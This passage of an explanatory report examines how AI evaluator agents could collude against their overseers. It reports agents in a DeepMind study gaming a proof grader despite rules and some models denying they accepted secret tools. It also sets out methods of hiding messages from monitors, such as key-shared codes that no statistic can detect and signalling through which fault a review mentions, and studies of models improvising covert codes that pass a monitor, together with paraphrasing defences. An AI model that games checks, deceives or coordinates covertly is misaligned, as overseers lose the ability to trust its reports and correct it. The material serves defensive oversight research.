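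A Google DeepMind study had more mixed results on shared notes, because many of the agents objected to what they found. Its 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, were not evaluators either. They had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a formal language that an automatic grader could check. They had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library, and their instructions forbade cheating. The figures here come from Clark and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

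In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off a trivial statement as a proof. Within another 27 minutes, agents had used the flaw to get the remaining 34 marked as solved.

The exploit spread mainly through the library. Whenever the grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for everyone to study, so the library included fake proofs that the grader had approved. Agents looking for good techniques worked out the trick and saved it in their own notes. A review panel would have the same problem if its shared memory automatically kept every review that led to an approved change, because one lenient review would become an example for later reviewers.

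The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Response to the exploit | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used it despite the rules | 9% |
| Hesitated at first, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and raised the alarm | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 24 objected to it. One checked the library, told three colleagues that they had been swindled, filed formal complaints and stopped work until someone restored the rules. Another confirmed that the exploit worked but did not use it, posted a public warning, reported the flaw to the organisers and quit.

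These warnings didn't stop the cheating. The complaints went to an address that nobody monitored during the run, and the objectors had no way to challenge a proof or remove it from the library. Each problem also went permanently to whichever agent solved it first, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the problem to a fake. One of the agents that changed its mind had watched others cheat without consequences and decided that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff".

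The 14% of DeepMind's agents that cheated can't be compared directly with METR's figure of 90% for agents on OpenAI's board that joined the attack. Most of DeepMind's agents never learned of the exploit, while METR counted only agents that had already spent hours on a board full of plans to cheat. The agents also ran on different models and had different tasks, and many of OpenAI's had no honest way to succeed.

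DeepMind's researchers argue that the channels that spread the exploit also made resistance possible. According to The Next Web's account of their view, cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. The claim about the audit is convincing, since agents uncovered the fraud by reading the library. The claim about prevention is only partly convincing, because the agent that found the flaw did so alone and would presumably have used it anyway, but others learned it from the library. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but neither account mentions a run without a library, which would show how much of the cheating depended on it.

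For a panel of reviewers, the objectors' lack of power is the easiest of these problems to fix. A reviewer that finds a bad rule in the shared notes could be allowed to suspend it until the engineer has looked at it. Reviewers should not be able to delete rules, because a lenient one could then delete a true warning.

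## Hidden messages in evaluation text

Anyone who found OpenAI's message board could read the agents' messages. Evaluators might instead hide a message inside an ordinary review comment, where a person reading the comment wouldn't notice it. This is steganography, which hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content.

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the standard version of the problem in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they exchange and will put them in solitary confinement if anything looks suspicious. An obviously encrypted letter would give them away, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look like ordinary news. According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), Simmons used the story to interest academics in a problem that was still classified. The United States and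 the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report the number of missiles but not their locations. Each side had to make sure the other's sensors weren't secretly sending more information than agreed.

*Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* (Schroeder de Witt, 2023) applied the problem to AI agents that work together while an overseer reads their messages. In the code example, two of the reviewers are the prisoners, their comments are the letters, and the warden is the engineer or a monitor that reads the comments. Suppose the first reviewer has seen the invoice flaw and wants the second to let it through. It needs to pass only one bit, a yes or no on whether to approve, whereas an escape plan needs times and places.

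### How a message can be hidden perfectly

The usual model comes from *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000). The cover text is an ordinary message of the kind the reader expects. The sender uses an encoder to hide a message in the cover text, and the recipient uses a decoder to extract it. The sender and recipient share a secret key. The model assumes that the reader knows everything about the method except the key, because methods seldom stay secret for long.

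Suppose honest reviewers end their comments in one of two ways, A or B, which are equally common and mean the same thing. Two colluding reviewers could agree that A means "approve" and B means "reject". If the first reviewer wants 90% of changes approved, 90% of its comments will end in A. An overseer who flags any reviewer that uses A in at least 15 of 20 comments would detect this code 99% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest reviewer 2% of the time.

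Now suppose the two reviewers also share a secret list of coin flips, one for each review. If the coin landed heads, A means "approve", and if it landed tails, B does. The second reviewer can still read every message, but the first reviewer's comments now end in A half the time whatever message it sends, so counting the endings cannot reveal the code.

The second scheme meets Cachin's criterion for perfect hiding, which is that messages carrying a secret have exactly the same probability distribution as ordinary ones. Cachin measures the difference between the distributions by their relative entropy:

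D = Σ P(x) × log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability that an ordinary message is x, Q(x) is the probability that a message carrying a secret is x, and the sum covers every possible message. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the first code, D is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.1), or about 0.74 bits per comment. For any fixed rate of false alarms, the overseer's chance of missing such a code shrinks exponentially with the number of comments, and faster if D is larger.

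With the coin flips, D is zero. To judge from the text whether a comment hides a secret, an overseer can only compare how likely the comment is with and without one. If those probabilities are equal for every comment, the overseer can do no better than guess.

Cachin points out that the criterion is only as good as the description of ordinary messages. A secret can hide perfectly among random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Honest review comments vary with the code, the reviewer and the instructions, and nobody knows their exact distribution. Colluding reviewers might therefore imitate it slightly wrong, but the overseer might also be unable to detect the difference.

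### What the two parties have to share

Without the list of coin flips, the second reviewer would know no more than the overseer, who could then run the same decoder and see whether a message comes out. Von Ahn and Hopper explain in *Public-Key Steganography* that secure hiding is impossible without a shared secret in models like Cachin's. They get around this with public-key cryptography, in which the recipient publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. The two parties then don't need to exchange a secret beforehand, but the scheme is secure only against an overseer with limited computing power.

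If two copies of a model share a secret that their overseer doesn't have, it is more likely to come from their shared experience than from their weights or a stored key. The overseer can use a third copy, with the same weights, as the monitor, and can read any shared memory file that holds a key. But reviewers who remember many earlier jobs may know things about each other's habits that a monitor reading one comment at a time does not.

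### Codes in the wording and codes in the content

Anderson and Petitcolas describe a postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had kept the telegram's plain meaning but destroyed a second meaning that depended on the exact word.

A sender can also encode a message in its choice of what to say. Suppose a reviewer has found eight real but trivial faults and would be equally likely to mention any one of them. Its choice of which fault to mention can carry three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), and a choice between just two faults would be enough to signal "approve this". Rewording the comment doesn't remove the message, because the comment still mentions the same fault.

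Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, proved a general version of this point. Even an ideal paraphraser only limits a hidden channel to the semantic entropy, a measure of how freely the sender can choose its meaning. To close the channel completely, the overseer would have to change what the comments say. The overseer often can't tell whether a reviewer mentioned one fault instead of another as a signal or because it noticed that fault first.

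A one-bit code is also hard to find because colluding reviewers seldom need it. Suppose that one change in 50 contains a flaw that both reviewers notice, and that the first reviewer always ends its comment on such a change with A, meaning "let it through". It ends its other comments with A or B at random, so it uses A in 51% of all its comments instead of 50%. The overseer would need about 27,000 comments to detect this difference with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the code. The second reviewer avoids this problem because it looks for the signal only when it has noticed a flaw itself.

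An overseer who knew which changes were flawed could easily find this code, because an honest reviewer would end its comments with A on ten flawed changes in a row only about once in 1,000 times.

### What GPT-4 could do

Motwani and colleagues carried out an early systematic study of hidden messages between language models. To explain why agents might send such messages, they divide an agent's objective into doing its task and avoiding punishment for breaking the rules. If collusion helps with the task and the overseer punishes only the collusion it detects, secret collusion scores better than honesty or open collusion. Optimising an agent for a badly specified objective can therefore lead to secret collusion even if the agent had no prior wish to deceive.

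Researchers tested GPT-4 on the skills that hidden messages require. When two copies separately chose a way to encode a message, they picked the same one about 56% of the time for simple schemes and about 16% for complex ones. GPT-4 could encode and decode text in Base64, a standard computer format, 92% of the time, but it managed a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet only 54% of the time. It couldn't do the encryption that stronger schemes need. In a test with an overseer, GPT-4 agents coordinated through hidden messages without detection about 26% of the time.

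In one case study, GPT-4 received inside information about a company and instructions not to share it with a user who wanted investment advice. It refused to share the information until it was given some knowledge that the user also had and the overseer apparently lacked. It then passed on the information in hidden form. Because this was a case study, it doesn't show how often a model would do the same.

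Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models of the time couldn't use advanced steganography, and that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk, but they warned that the relevant skills had improved quickly with GPT-4. Perfectly secure methods for hiding messages in a language model's output already existed, but they required calculations that the models did badly. Schroeder de Witt noted that a model with the right software might not have to do those calculations itself.

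### Codes that newer models improvise

Tests of this ability differ in how much help the models get. Researchers may supply a code, as Denamganaï did for the sellers in the simulated market, or they may tell the models to communicate secretly and let them work out how. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave neither kind of help. They told one agent to keep a fact confidential and tested whether its partner learned to read it anyway.

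In the main experiment, the sender works for a security company and knows which of four network connections is malicious. It writes a short summary of a public incident report for a customer's agent, the receiver, which then blocks one of the four connections. The report is always the same and is unrelated to which connection is malicious. Before each summary is delivered, a monitor compares it with the report and withholds it if it seems to reveal which connection is malicious, contain a code or add claims the report doesn't support.

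The pair scores whenever the receiver blocks the malicious connection, so both agents gain if the secret gets through. After each round they learn whether they scored, and the sender also sees which connection the receiver blocked. Dineen and colleagues ran ten games of 60 rounds for each sender, with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the receiver and the monitor. They then tested each pair 16 more times, counting a blocked summary as a failure. A receiver guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

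| Sender | Receiver chose correctly (%) | Summaries that passed the monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9 | 94.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 10 |

Opus 5's average combines three games in which it communicated the secret and seven in which it failed. Sonnet 5 scored below chance because the monitor blocked nearly all its final summaries, so its score is weak evidence of what the receiver could have learned from them.

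Sol's final summaries were useful only to a receiver that had access to the earlier rounds. Without them, Sol as the receiver chose correctly from the same summaries 26.2% of the time. Providing the eight most recent rounds restored its accuracy to 95.6%. When Dineen and colleagues swapped in a summary that the sender had written about a different connection, the receiver blocked that other connection in all 160 tests. The pair's history served as the shared secret, which the monitor lacked because it read each summary by itself.

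The monitor approved some summaries that it should have flagged. Several from Sol and Terra added claims that the public report didn't support, and four spelled out the answer in their opening words. After Dineen and colleagues removed all of these, the receiver got 220 of the remaining 228 right with its memory and 63 without it, so the result doesn't depend on the monitor's obvious mistakes.

In a simpler experiment, the sender chose each round from four ready-made sentences with much the same meaning. After 24 rounds, pairs of Sol agents communicated the secret 95% of the time, but they needed feedback to get there. Dineen and colleagues took 20 pairs that had reached 54% after eight rounds and continued each game twice, once with feedback on whether the pair had scored and once with that feedback removed. By round 24, the pairs reached 88% with feedback and 58% without it.

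A fixed code is easy to learn from such feedback. Four secrets and four sentences allow 24 codes. Dineen and colleagues calculated that a receiver that ruled out codes the feedback contradicted, and guessed the most likely answer from the rest, would be right 97% of the time after eight rounds. Two verdicts, "approve" and "reject", and two signals allow only two codes, so one round identifies the right code whether the guess is right or wrong. Reviewers could therefore learn a one-bit code much faster than the agents in these games learned theirs, provided that the sender used its signals consistently.

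The result depends on the set-up. In an earlier version that also required confidentiality, only two of 20 pairs of Sol agents succeeded, while all seven pairs succeeded in a version that allowed the sender to signal. These versions differed in several other ways, so it is hard to tell why the success rates differed. The experiments also do not establish that the sender meant to leak the secret, since it might just have repeated wording that had scored before.

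### Whether agents choose to collude

An agent that can hide messages might still refuse to. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested willingness separately by offering agents secret tools that gave an advantage in two games, a card game of bluffing and a game about a shared resource. One tool was a private channel to another player, and the other provided strategic hints. The standard offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the agent's chosen partner also accepted.

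Ten of the 12 models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same private channel neutrally, Claude accepted it every time and Qwen accepted it 58% of the time. These two models accepted harmless tools described in the same way at most 37% of the time, so the neutral description alone doesn't explain why they accepted the channel. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance fell to 16% or less among the larger models.

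Zeng and Rudzicz also tested four newer models in the card game. The table shows how often each model accepted an offer that didn't mention an observer. Each figure is from 50 trials.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair (%) | Channel, described neutrally (%) | Hints, described as unfair (%) | Hints, described neutrally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
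| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A model that refuses a tool labelled as unfair may therefore accept it without the label, and a colluding partner has no reason to supply one. Mentioning an outside evaluator, even one that couldn't see the model's decision, also made Sonnet 5 refuse every tool. An overseer testing for willingness could mistake a reaction to the test for a refusal that would hold outside it.

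Some models later denied what they had done. Zeng and Rudzicz asked models that had accepted a neutrally described tool whether they had accepted it. When the observer could check the record, the models almost always told the truth. When the observer could not check, Sonnet 5 denied it every time, the two OpenAI models sometimes did, and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting some fair tools, so its denials may have had little to do with collusion. An overseer should still check the logs instead of asking the evaluators.

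In the card game, players place cards face down and say what they are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. Zeng and Rudzicz measured how the tools affected play in only four small open models. After two players gained a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score per game rose from about 10 points to 32. About 74% of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. This roughly resembles two reviewers agreeing not to report each other's mistakes, although bluffing is a normal part of the game, unlike approving a known flaw in a review.

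GPT-4.1 accepted the unfair private channel every time, but the channel opened in only 30% of cases because GPT-4.1 usually invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. Mixing models on a review panel could help prevent collusion in the same way, if at least one model refuses and a reviewer willing to collude can't do so without it.

These offers give an agent a clear moment to refuse. Dineen and colleagues' agents had no such moment, because nobody offered them a code and they developed their own over many rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair private channel in only 6% of trials, but as a sender it passed on the confidential finding almost every time. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different, but a model's refusal of an offered channel is little reassurance about how it will behave as a sender.

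### How far the games apply to evaluators

The agents in these studies weren't grading or reviewing work. Dineen and colleagues' pairs met repeatedly, remembered earlier rounds, learned whether each message had worked and shared a reward when it did. A panel of stateless reviewers lacks that history. Reviewers with persistent memory could build it up if they can see one another's verdicts and find out which changes the engineer merged. They would also need a motive for getting a flawed change approved, such as a reward for agreement or a goal of protecting the coding agent.

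A secret code might take longer to develop in real code reviews. In Dineen and colleagues' main experiment, the public report was always the same, so the receiver could concentrate on small differences in wording. Real review comments also vary with the software under review, which makes a signal harder to pick out. However, the report varied in the version that allowed signalling, and all seven pairs still succeeded. Varied material therefore does not guarantee safety, at least when the sender is free to signal.

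The monitor's task was also harder than necessary because it had no access to the earlier messages or their results. In one set of games with the four ready-made sentences, Dineen and colleagues used the receiver's history to build a simple decoder that matched each sentence with the guess that had most often been right after it. The decoder correctly decoded 61% of the final messages, compared with 65% for the receiver. Free-form comments would be harder to decode, but an overseer who keeps the reviewers' comments, verdicts and results together has much of the history that their code depends on.

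## Coordination without any message

Evaluators may be able to coordinate even if an overseer blocks every message between them. The economist Thomas Schelling described how people do this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked a group of students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two couldn't talk beforehand. Any place and time would work if both people chose it, but the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Economists call such an answer a focal point, or Schelling point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to find it obvious.

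In one of Schelling's simpler puzzles, two players won a prize if they both said "heads" or both said "tails", and 31 of 44 players said "heads". In another, three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order. Players who chose an order at random would all agree once in 36 attempts. But 9 of the 12 people in the first role wrote ABC, as did 10 of 12 in the second and 14 of 16 in the third. Three people drawn at random, one from each role, would therefore have agreed on ABC about 55% of the time.

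Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, repeated such puzzles under controlled conditions and for money. To learn why people match, they compared people who simply picked an answer with people who had to match a partner. They found that people sometimes match because they share a habit and give the same answer without trying, and sometimes because they look for the answer a partner would expect, even if they would not otherwise have picked it.

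### The chance of a match

Suppose two evaluators choose separately from the same n options and have the same habits, so that each picks the first option with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and so on. The probability that they match is the sum of the squares:

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

If two evaluators independently choose among four options with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, they match in 52% of cases (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), compared with 25% if they chose uniformly at random. For three evaluators, the sum uses cubes instead of squares, so all three match in 34.6% of cases, compared with 6.25% for uniform random choice.

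Evaluators that try to match can do better than this. An evaluator that always picks the most common option will match one acting from habit 70% of the time, and two evaluators that always pick it will always match each other.

Identical copies of a model can coordinate without trying to. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) points out that two copies of a deterministic model always make the same choice when they receive the same input. This holds for any number of copies or options. Real instances seldom match perfectly, because their output usually varies at random and their inputs differ if they have separate roles or have read different files.

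Evaluators with different habits can match each other's choices less often than chance. Suppose two evaluators each choose one of four options 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If they favor different options, they match in 16% of cases, compared with 25% if they chose at random. The main hope behind building a panel from several models is that their habits will differ in this way.

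### How well copies of one model coordinate

Two instances of one model have learned the same associations from the same training, so each can use what it would do itself to predict what the other would probably do. Two strangers in New York don't share that training and have to guess what the other finds obvious.

Ballestero and colleagues measured how often this works. They gave 16 language models 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour, and repeated each task 50 times in fresh contexts. In one version, any valid answer was accepted. In the others, the model earned a reward only if its answer matched another model's, or only if it differed. They also recruited 301 people for the same tasks. The table shows how often two independent choosers gave the same answer.

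| Task | Two copies of one model (%) | Two different models (%) | Two people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58 | 37 | 14 |
| Match the other's answer | 72 | 53 | 31 |
| Differ from the other's answer | 27 | 9 | 4 |

Copies of the same model already agreed 58% of the time when nothing depended on it, so most of their agreement needed no strategy. But the models did change their answers when they had to match, and across all of them the number 1 rose from 5.8% of answers when any positive number would do to 78.8%. A reward for matching did not increase agreement in every model. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself 89% of the time without the reward and 79% with it.

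Telling a model that it was playing an identical copy of itself, or a person, made little difference on average to how often the answers matched. The copies seem to have relied more on shared associations than on reasoning about being copies. An overseer would therefore gain little by hiding from evaluators that they run on the same model.

The last row of the table also matters for honest panels. Copies that were trying to differ still gave the same answer 27% of the time, so assigning each reviewer a class of fault, as in Anthropic's sample instruction, is more reliable than telling three copies to look for different faults from one another.

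Reviewers would more often have to choose from a list that they can all see. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this kind of choice, using questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered five times of the week. People who were trying to match each other's answers overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers.

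In such questions the models often defaulted to the first option in the list, sometimes explaining that another language model would probably do the same. This is a poor focal point if the lists are in different orders, as they were in this experiment. More reasoning didn't help GPT-oss-120B, which wrote longer and more elaborate arguments at its higher reasoning settings but still often chose the first option. An overseer who gives several evaluators the same list of work can therefore remove one obvious focal point by shuffling the list separately for each of them.

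### When silence is a risk

Those experiments had no penalty for failing to match. But a reviewer that stays silent about a flaw takes a risk, because if the others report it, the change is blocked anyway and the engineer can see which reviewer didn't report it.

Game theorists call a choice of this kind a stag hunt. Both players do best if they both take the risky option, but a player who takes it alone does worse than one who plays safe. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on seven types of two-player game, including the stag hunt. Each instance was given the table of payoffs and told that the other player ran on the same model. It had one move and no way to communicate. A pair scored 1 for the best joint result, −1 for the worst, and 0 for doing only as well as the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, a standard benchmark for players without a shared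 signal.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the stag hunt, and two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9. The risk of being the only one to keep quiet may therefore not deter copies much. However, these models were given the payoffs and told to maximise their own reward. A reviewer would have to infer that the other reviewers also aimed to let the flaw through.

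The same set of games included the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Copies that pursue only their own gain should always betray and score 0. Most of the open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60, so copies cooperated at least some of the time. Rewards for the first conspirator to confess may therefore work less well on copies than on people.

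Copies did worse when they had to choose different actions. Several small models scored below −0.5 in a game that rewarded different choices, because both instances kept making the same one. The larger commercial models avoided this problem, and GPT-5.6 Luna again scored at least 0.86.

Coordination also became much harder in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues ran games between two teams of two or three instances each, using only the 11 open models because the commercial ones would have cost too much. In the game that rewarded both teams for making similar choices, eight of the 11 models fell below the benchmark even with only two actions. With three actions, the two best models fell below it as well. These results are somewhat reassuring about panels of several reviewers, but they come from small models, and the strongest models did far better than most of them in pairs.

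### What reviewers would have to agree on

When a single change has a visible flaw, rejecting it is the obvious verdict, because the reviewers' job is to find flaws. The honest verdict is therefore the focal point unless the reviewers share a reason to be lenient, such as wanting to protect the coding agent.

Even reviewers with such a reason couldn't approve everything, since the engineer would soon notice that the panel never rejects a change. They would have to let only a few flawed changes through and all choose the same ones. Suppose all three reviewers notice flaws in 20 changes in a month and are willing to let one through. If each picks at random, all three pick the same change once in 400 months on average. If one change stands out, perhaps because it is the last before a release, and each reviewer picks it 70% of the time, they all pick it in 34% of months.

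Choosing one item from a visible list is like matching a label in the experiments. Real reviewers usually see one change at a time, so they would need a rule for recognising the right change when it arrives, without knowing which changes will follow. "The last change before a release" works only if each reviewer can tell when a release is due.

To carry out a harmful plan, reviewers must agree on much more than which change to pass. They might also have to agree on what kind of flaw is worth hiding, which harmless faults to mention instead, and when to stop. Suppose a plan has five parts and two copies match on each part 72% of the time, the rate in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. If the parts are independent, the copies match on the whole plan only 19% of the time (0.72⁵). A third reviewer would lower this further.

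Some parts of a plan require the reviewers to act differently from each other, which is harder than matching. For example, a panel that always agrees may look suspicious, so the reviewers might want one of them to object to something trivial. They would have to choose different roles without discussing who takes which, and many of the small models in Sinishaw and colleagues' games failed at this. Fixed roles would make it easier, because all three reviewers could think of the rule "the security reviewer objects".

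These calculations apply to a single attempt. Reviewers who remember earlier jobs could adjust after each failure, as the agents that developed private codes did. Most focal point experiments ruled this out by giving each instance one choice and no memory.

### Two sellers that use one model

Coordination can also develop when no instance tries to predict another. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses a market in which two competing sellers ask the same language model what price to charge. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and retraining changes that tendency over time. A second quantity, which the paper calls output fidelity, measures how closely the recommendations follow that tendency instead of varying at random.

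A simplified example suggests why it matters that both sellers use one model. Suppose each seller earns 10 if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. With separate advisers, a low price always earns a seller 4 more, whatever the other does. Now suppose one model gives both sellers the same recommendation with probability r and otherwise advises them independently. The average advantage of a high-price recommendation is then:

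4r − 4(1 − r) = 8r − 4

When r is above one half, high-price recommendations earn more, so retraining the model on the sellers' profits will strengthen those recommendations. Neither seller has agreed to anything, and the model needn't represent the other seller.

Cao and Hu's own model has a similar threshold. Below a critical level of fidelity, the market always ends up with competitive prices. Above it, prices can settle at either a competitive or a collusive level, depending on the model's initial tendency. At perfect fidelity, the sellers end up colluding fully unless the model starts at one of the two extremes. Retraining less often makes collusion more stable once it has begun, because larger batches of data smooth out the chance runs of low prices that might otherwise restore competition. Occasional low prices continue even in the collusive market, which gives the sellers an innocent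 explanation for their behaviour.

Cao and Hu's results are theoretical and concern prices, but a review panel could meet the same conditions. Suppose a company's reviewers are copies of one model, and it retrains them on a reward for agreeing with one another. If the copies share a slight tendency to approve a certain kind of change too readily, they will usually agree on such changes, earn the reward and become more lenient.

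The theory also shows that consistency conflicts with independence. Companies often reduce the randomness of a model's output so that it gives the same change the same verdict every time. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, the lowest randomness setting made copies agree more often in all three tasks, including the one that rewarded them for differing.

### Whether different models remove the problem

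A natural remedy is to build the panel from models by different developers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten honest copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Different models also coordinate less well. In Ballestero and colleagues' matching task, agreement fell from 72% between copies to 53% between different models. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group.

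But 53% is still far above the 31% that people managed. By this measure, a company that replaced its human inspectors with several different AI models would have a panel better able to coordinate without communicating.

Overlapping training data is a plausible reason. Developers train their models on large parts of the same public internet, where the number 1 and the letter E are prominent, so using models from different developers doesn't remove the overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers the same explanation for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. It also suggests that similar training on human feedback and similar architectures may contribute, but it doesn't separate the three possible causes.

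Those correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though they might have nothing in common except not knowing the answers. Ballestero and colleagues' matching rates are better evidence that different models share focal points.

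Instructions can supply a focal point too. When Aharon and colleagues told their models that they and their partners came from Nottingham and should choose accordingly, a mixed group of models went from matching less often than people on the Nottingham questions to matching more often. Reviewers from different developers that read the same REVIEW.md file would share whatever stands out in it, such as the first rule on the list.

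Mixing models does more to prevent agreement on an elaborate plan than on a single label. With a 53% chance of agreeing on each part, two different models would agree on the whole five-part plan only 4% of the time, compared with 19% for two copies of the same model. For a single label, mixing reduces the chance of a match by about a quarter.

The greater benefit may come from differences in motive, since a reviewer with no motive to let the flaw through will report it even if it could easily guess what the others would do. But the peer-preservation experiments found a shared motive in models from different developers, so an overseer would also have to test each model's willingness to report.

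## Rewriting messages and restricting channels

An overseer has little control over what two models both find obvious, but much more control over the messages they exchange. The overseer can rewrite each message before its recipient reads it, or limit what reviewers may send, when, and to whom. All of these measures also remove some honest information.

### The paraphrasing defence, step by step

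Suppose the first code reviewer writes a comment for the second. In the paraphrasing defence, the overseer's software intercepts the comment, and a separate model, the paraphraser, rewrites it. The paraphraser receives the comment and perhaps the code, but not the first reviewer's private instructions, memory or verdict, which could indicate what a hidden message is about. A further check compares the rewrite with the original to confirm that the meaning is the same. The software then sends only the rewrite to the second reviewer and logs the original for the engineer.

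Denamganaï defines an ideal paraphraser as one that never sees the secret and whose output depends only on the message's meaning. Two comments that mean the same thing then produce the same rewrites with the same probabilities. If the reviewers have agreed that ending A means "approve" and ending B means "reject", the second reviewer can't tell from the rewrite which ending the first one chose. This works even if nobody has noticed the code, and even if the reviewers have disguised it with a secret list of coin flips. But if the reviewers signal through their choice of which fault to mention, the code survives, because every faithful rewrite mentions the same fault.

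The overseer also has to decide who checks the rewrite. The comment's author knows best what it meant, but a colluding author could reject rewrites until one happened to carry the signal. If the signal appeared by chance in half of all rewrites, this would take two attempts on average. Someone else should therefore compare the rewrite with the original.

Rewriting also takes time. Motwani and colleagues add that if the overseer changes the meaning of messages and not just their wording, the agents' records of the conversation can diverge, which can make the agents perform worse at their task.

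### How much gets through

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) reports an early test of whether paraphrasing removes hidden messages. The paper mainly concerns models that hide their own reasoning from a reader, but the same test applies to messages between reviewers. Roger and Greenblatt built encoders that hid a random string of bits in an answer, had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the answer, and had a decoder try to recover the string. They also had GPT-4 judge the answers before and after paraphrasing, since a paraphraser could remove any code by ruining the text. Some of the encoding schemes slightly changed the probabilities of words. Others chose one of 16 opening sentences, or had the model begin by stating an age between 0 and 63.

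If a scheme hides n bits and the decoder recovers all of them with probability f, Roger and Greenblatt estimate the capacity of the channel as:

C = n − f × log₂(1 / f) − (1 − f) × log₂[(2ⁿ − 1) / (1 − f)]

A choice among 16 openings can hide four bits. The channel would carry about 1.05 bits per answer if the decoder identified the opening half the time, and nothing if it identified the opening only one time in 16, the rate expected from guessing.

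Paraphrasing almost always reduced the capacity to below two bits per answer, or about three bits per kilobyte (roughly 1,000 characters). Answers to math problems kept most of their quality, while scores for general questions fell by 8%. Codes based on invented acronyms were among the hardest to remove, because a paraphraser can't easily tell them from real ones. A version that avoided suspicious-looking text still transmitted about two bits.

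Three bits per kilobyte is too little to hide much reasoning, but colluding reviewers need to hide far less. An approval takes one bit, which would fit in a comment of about 330 characters. Four kilobytes of comments would carry 12 bits, enough for 4,096 different messages.

The estimate also covers only the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt built, none of which was designed to defeat the paraphraser. They assumed that the overseer would train the paraphraser after the other model's weights were fixed. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) tested codes optimised against paraphrasers. According to Denamganaï, recipients still decoded these one-bit codes more than 90% of the time on AQuA-RAT, a set of mathematical problems. Roger and Greenblatt had also used AQuA-RAT, which was the easier of their two datasets to paraphrase. By their formula, a bit that arrives correctly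 90% of the time counts as only 0.53 bits, but two reviewers who want to let a flaw through could still use it to coordinate.

Newer models may also hide more information. In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 hid one of eight colours in each sentence. A decoder identified 95.7% of the colours in the original text and 54.8% after an adversarial paraphraser had rewritten it. The estimated capacity fell from about 39 bits per kilobyte to about 14, which is still nearly five times the 2023 figure. The comparison with 2023 is rough because the texts and encoding schemes were different.

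Agents can adapt to a paraphraser without training. Dineen and colleagues added one to their game about the malicious network connection, in which pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had learned to communicate the secret 98.8% of the time. The paraphraser was a separate Sol agent that saw only the public report and the message. When it rewrote the pairs' final messages, accuracy fell to 45%, compared with 25% for guessing.

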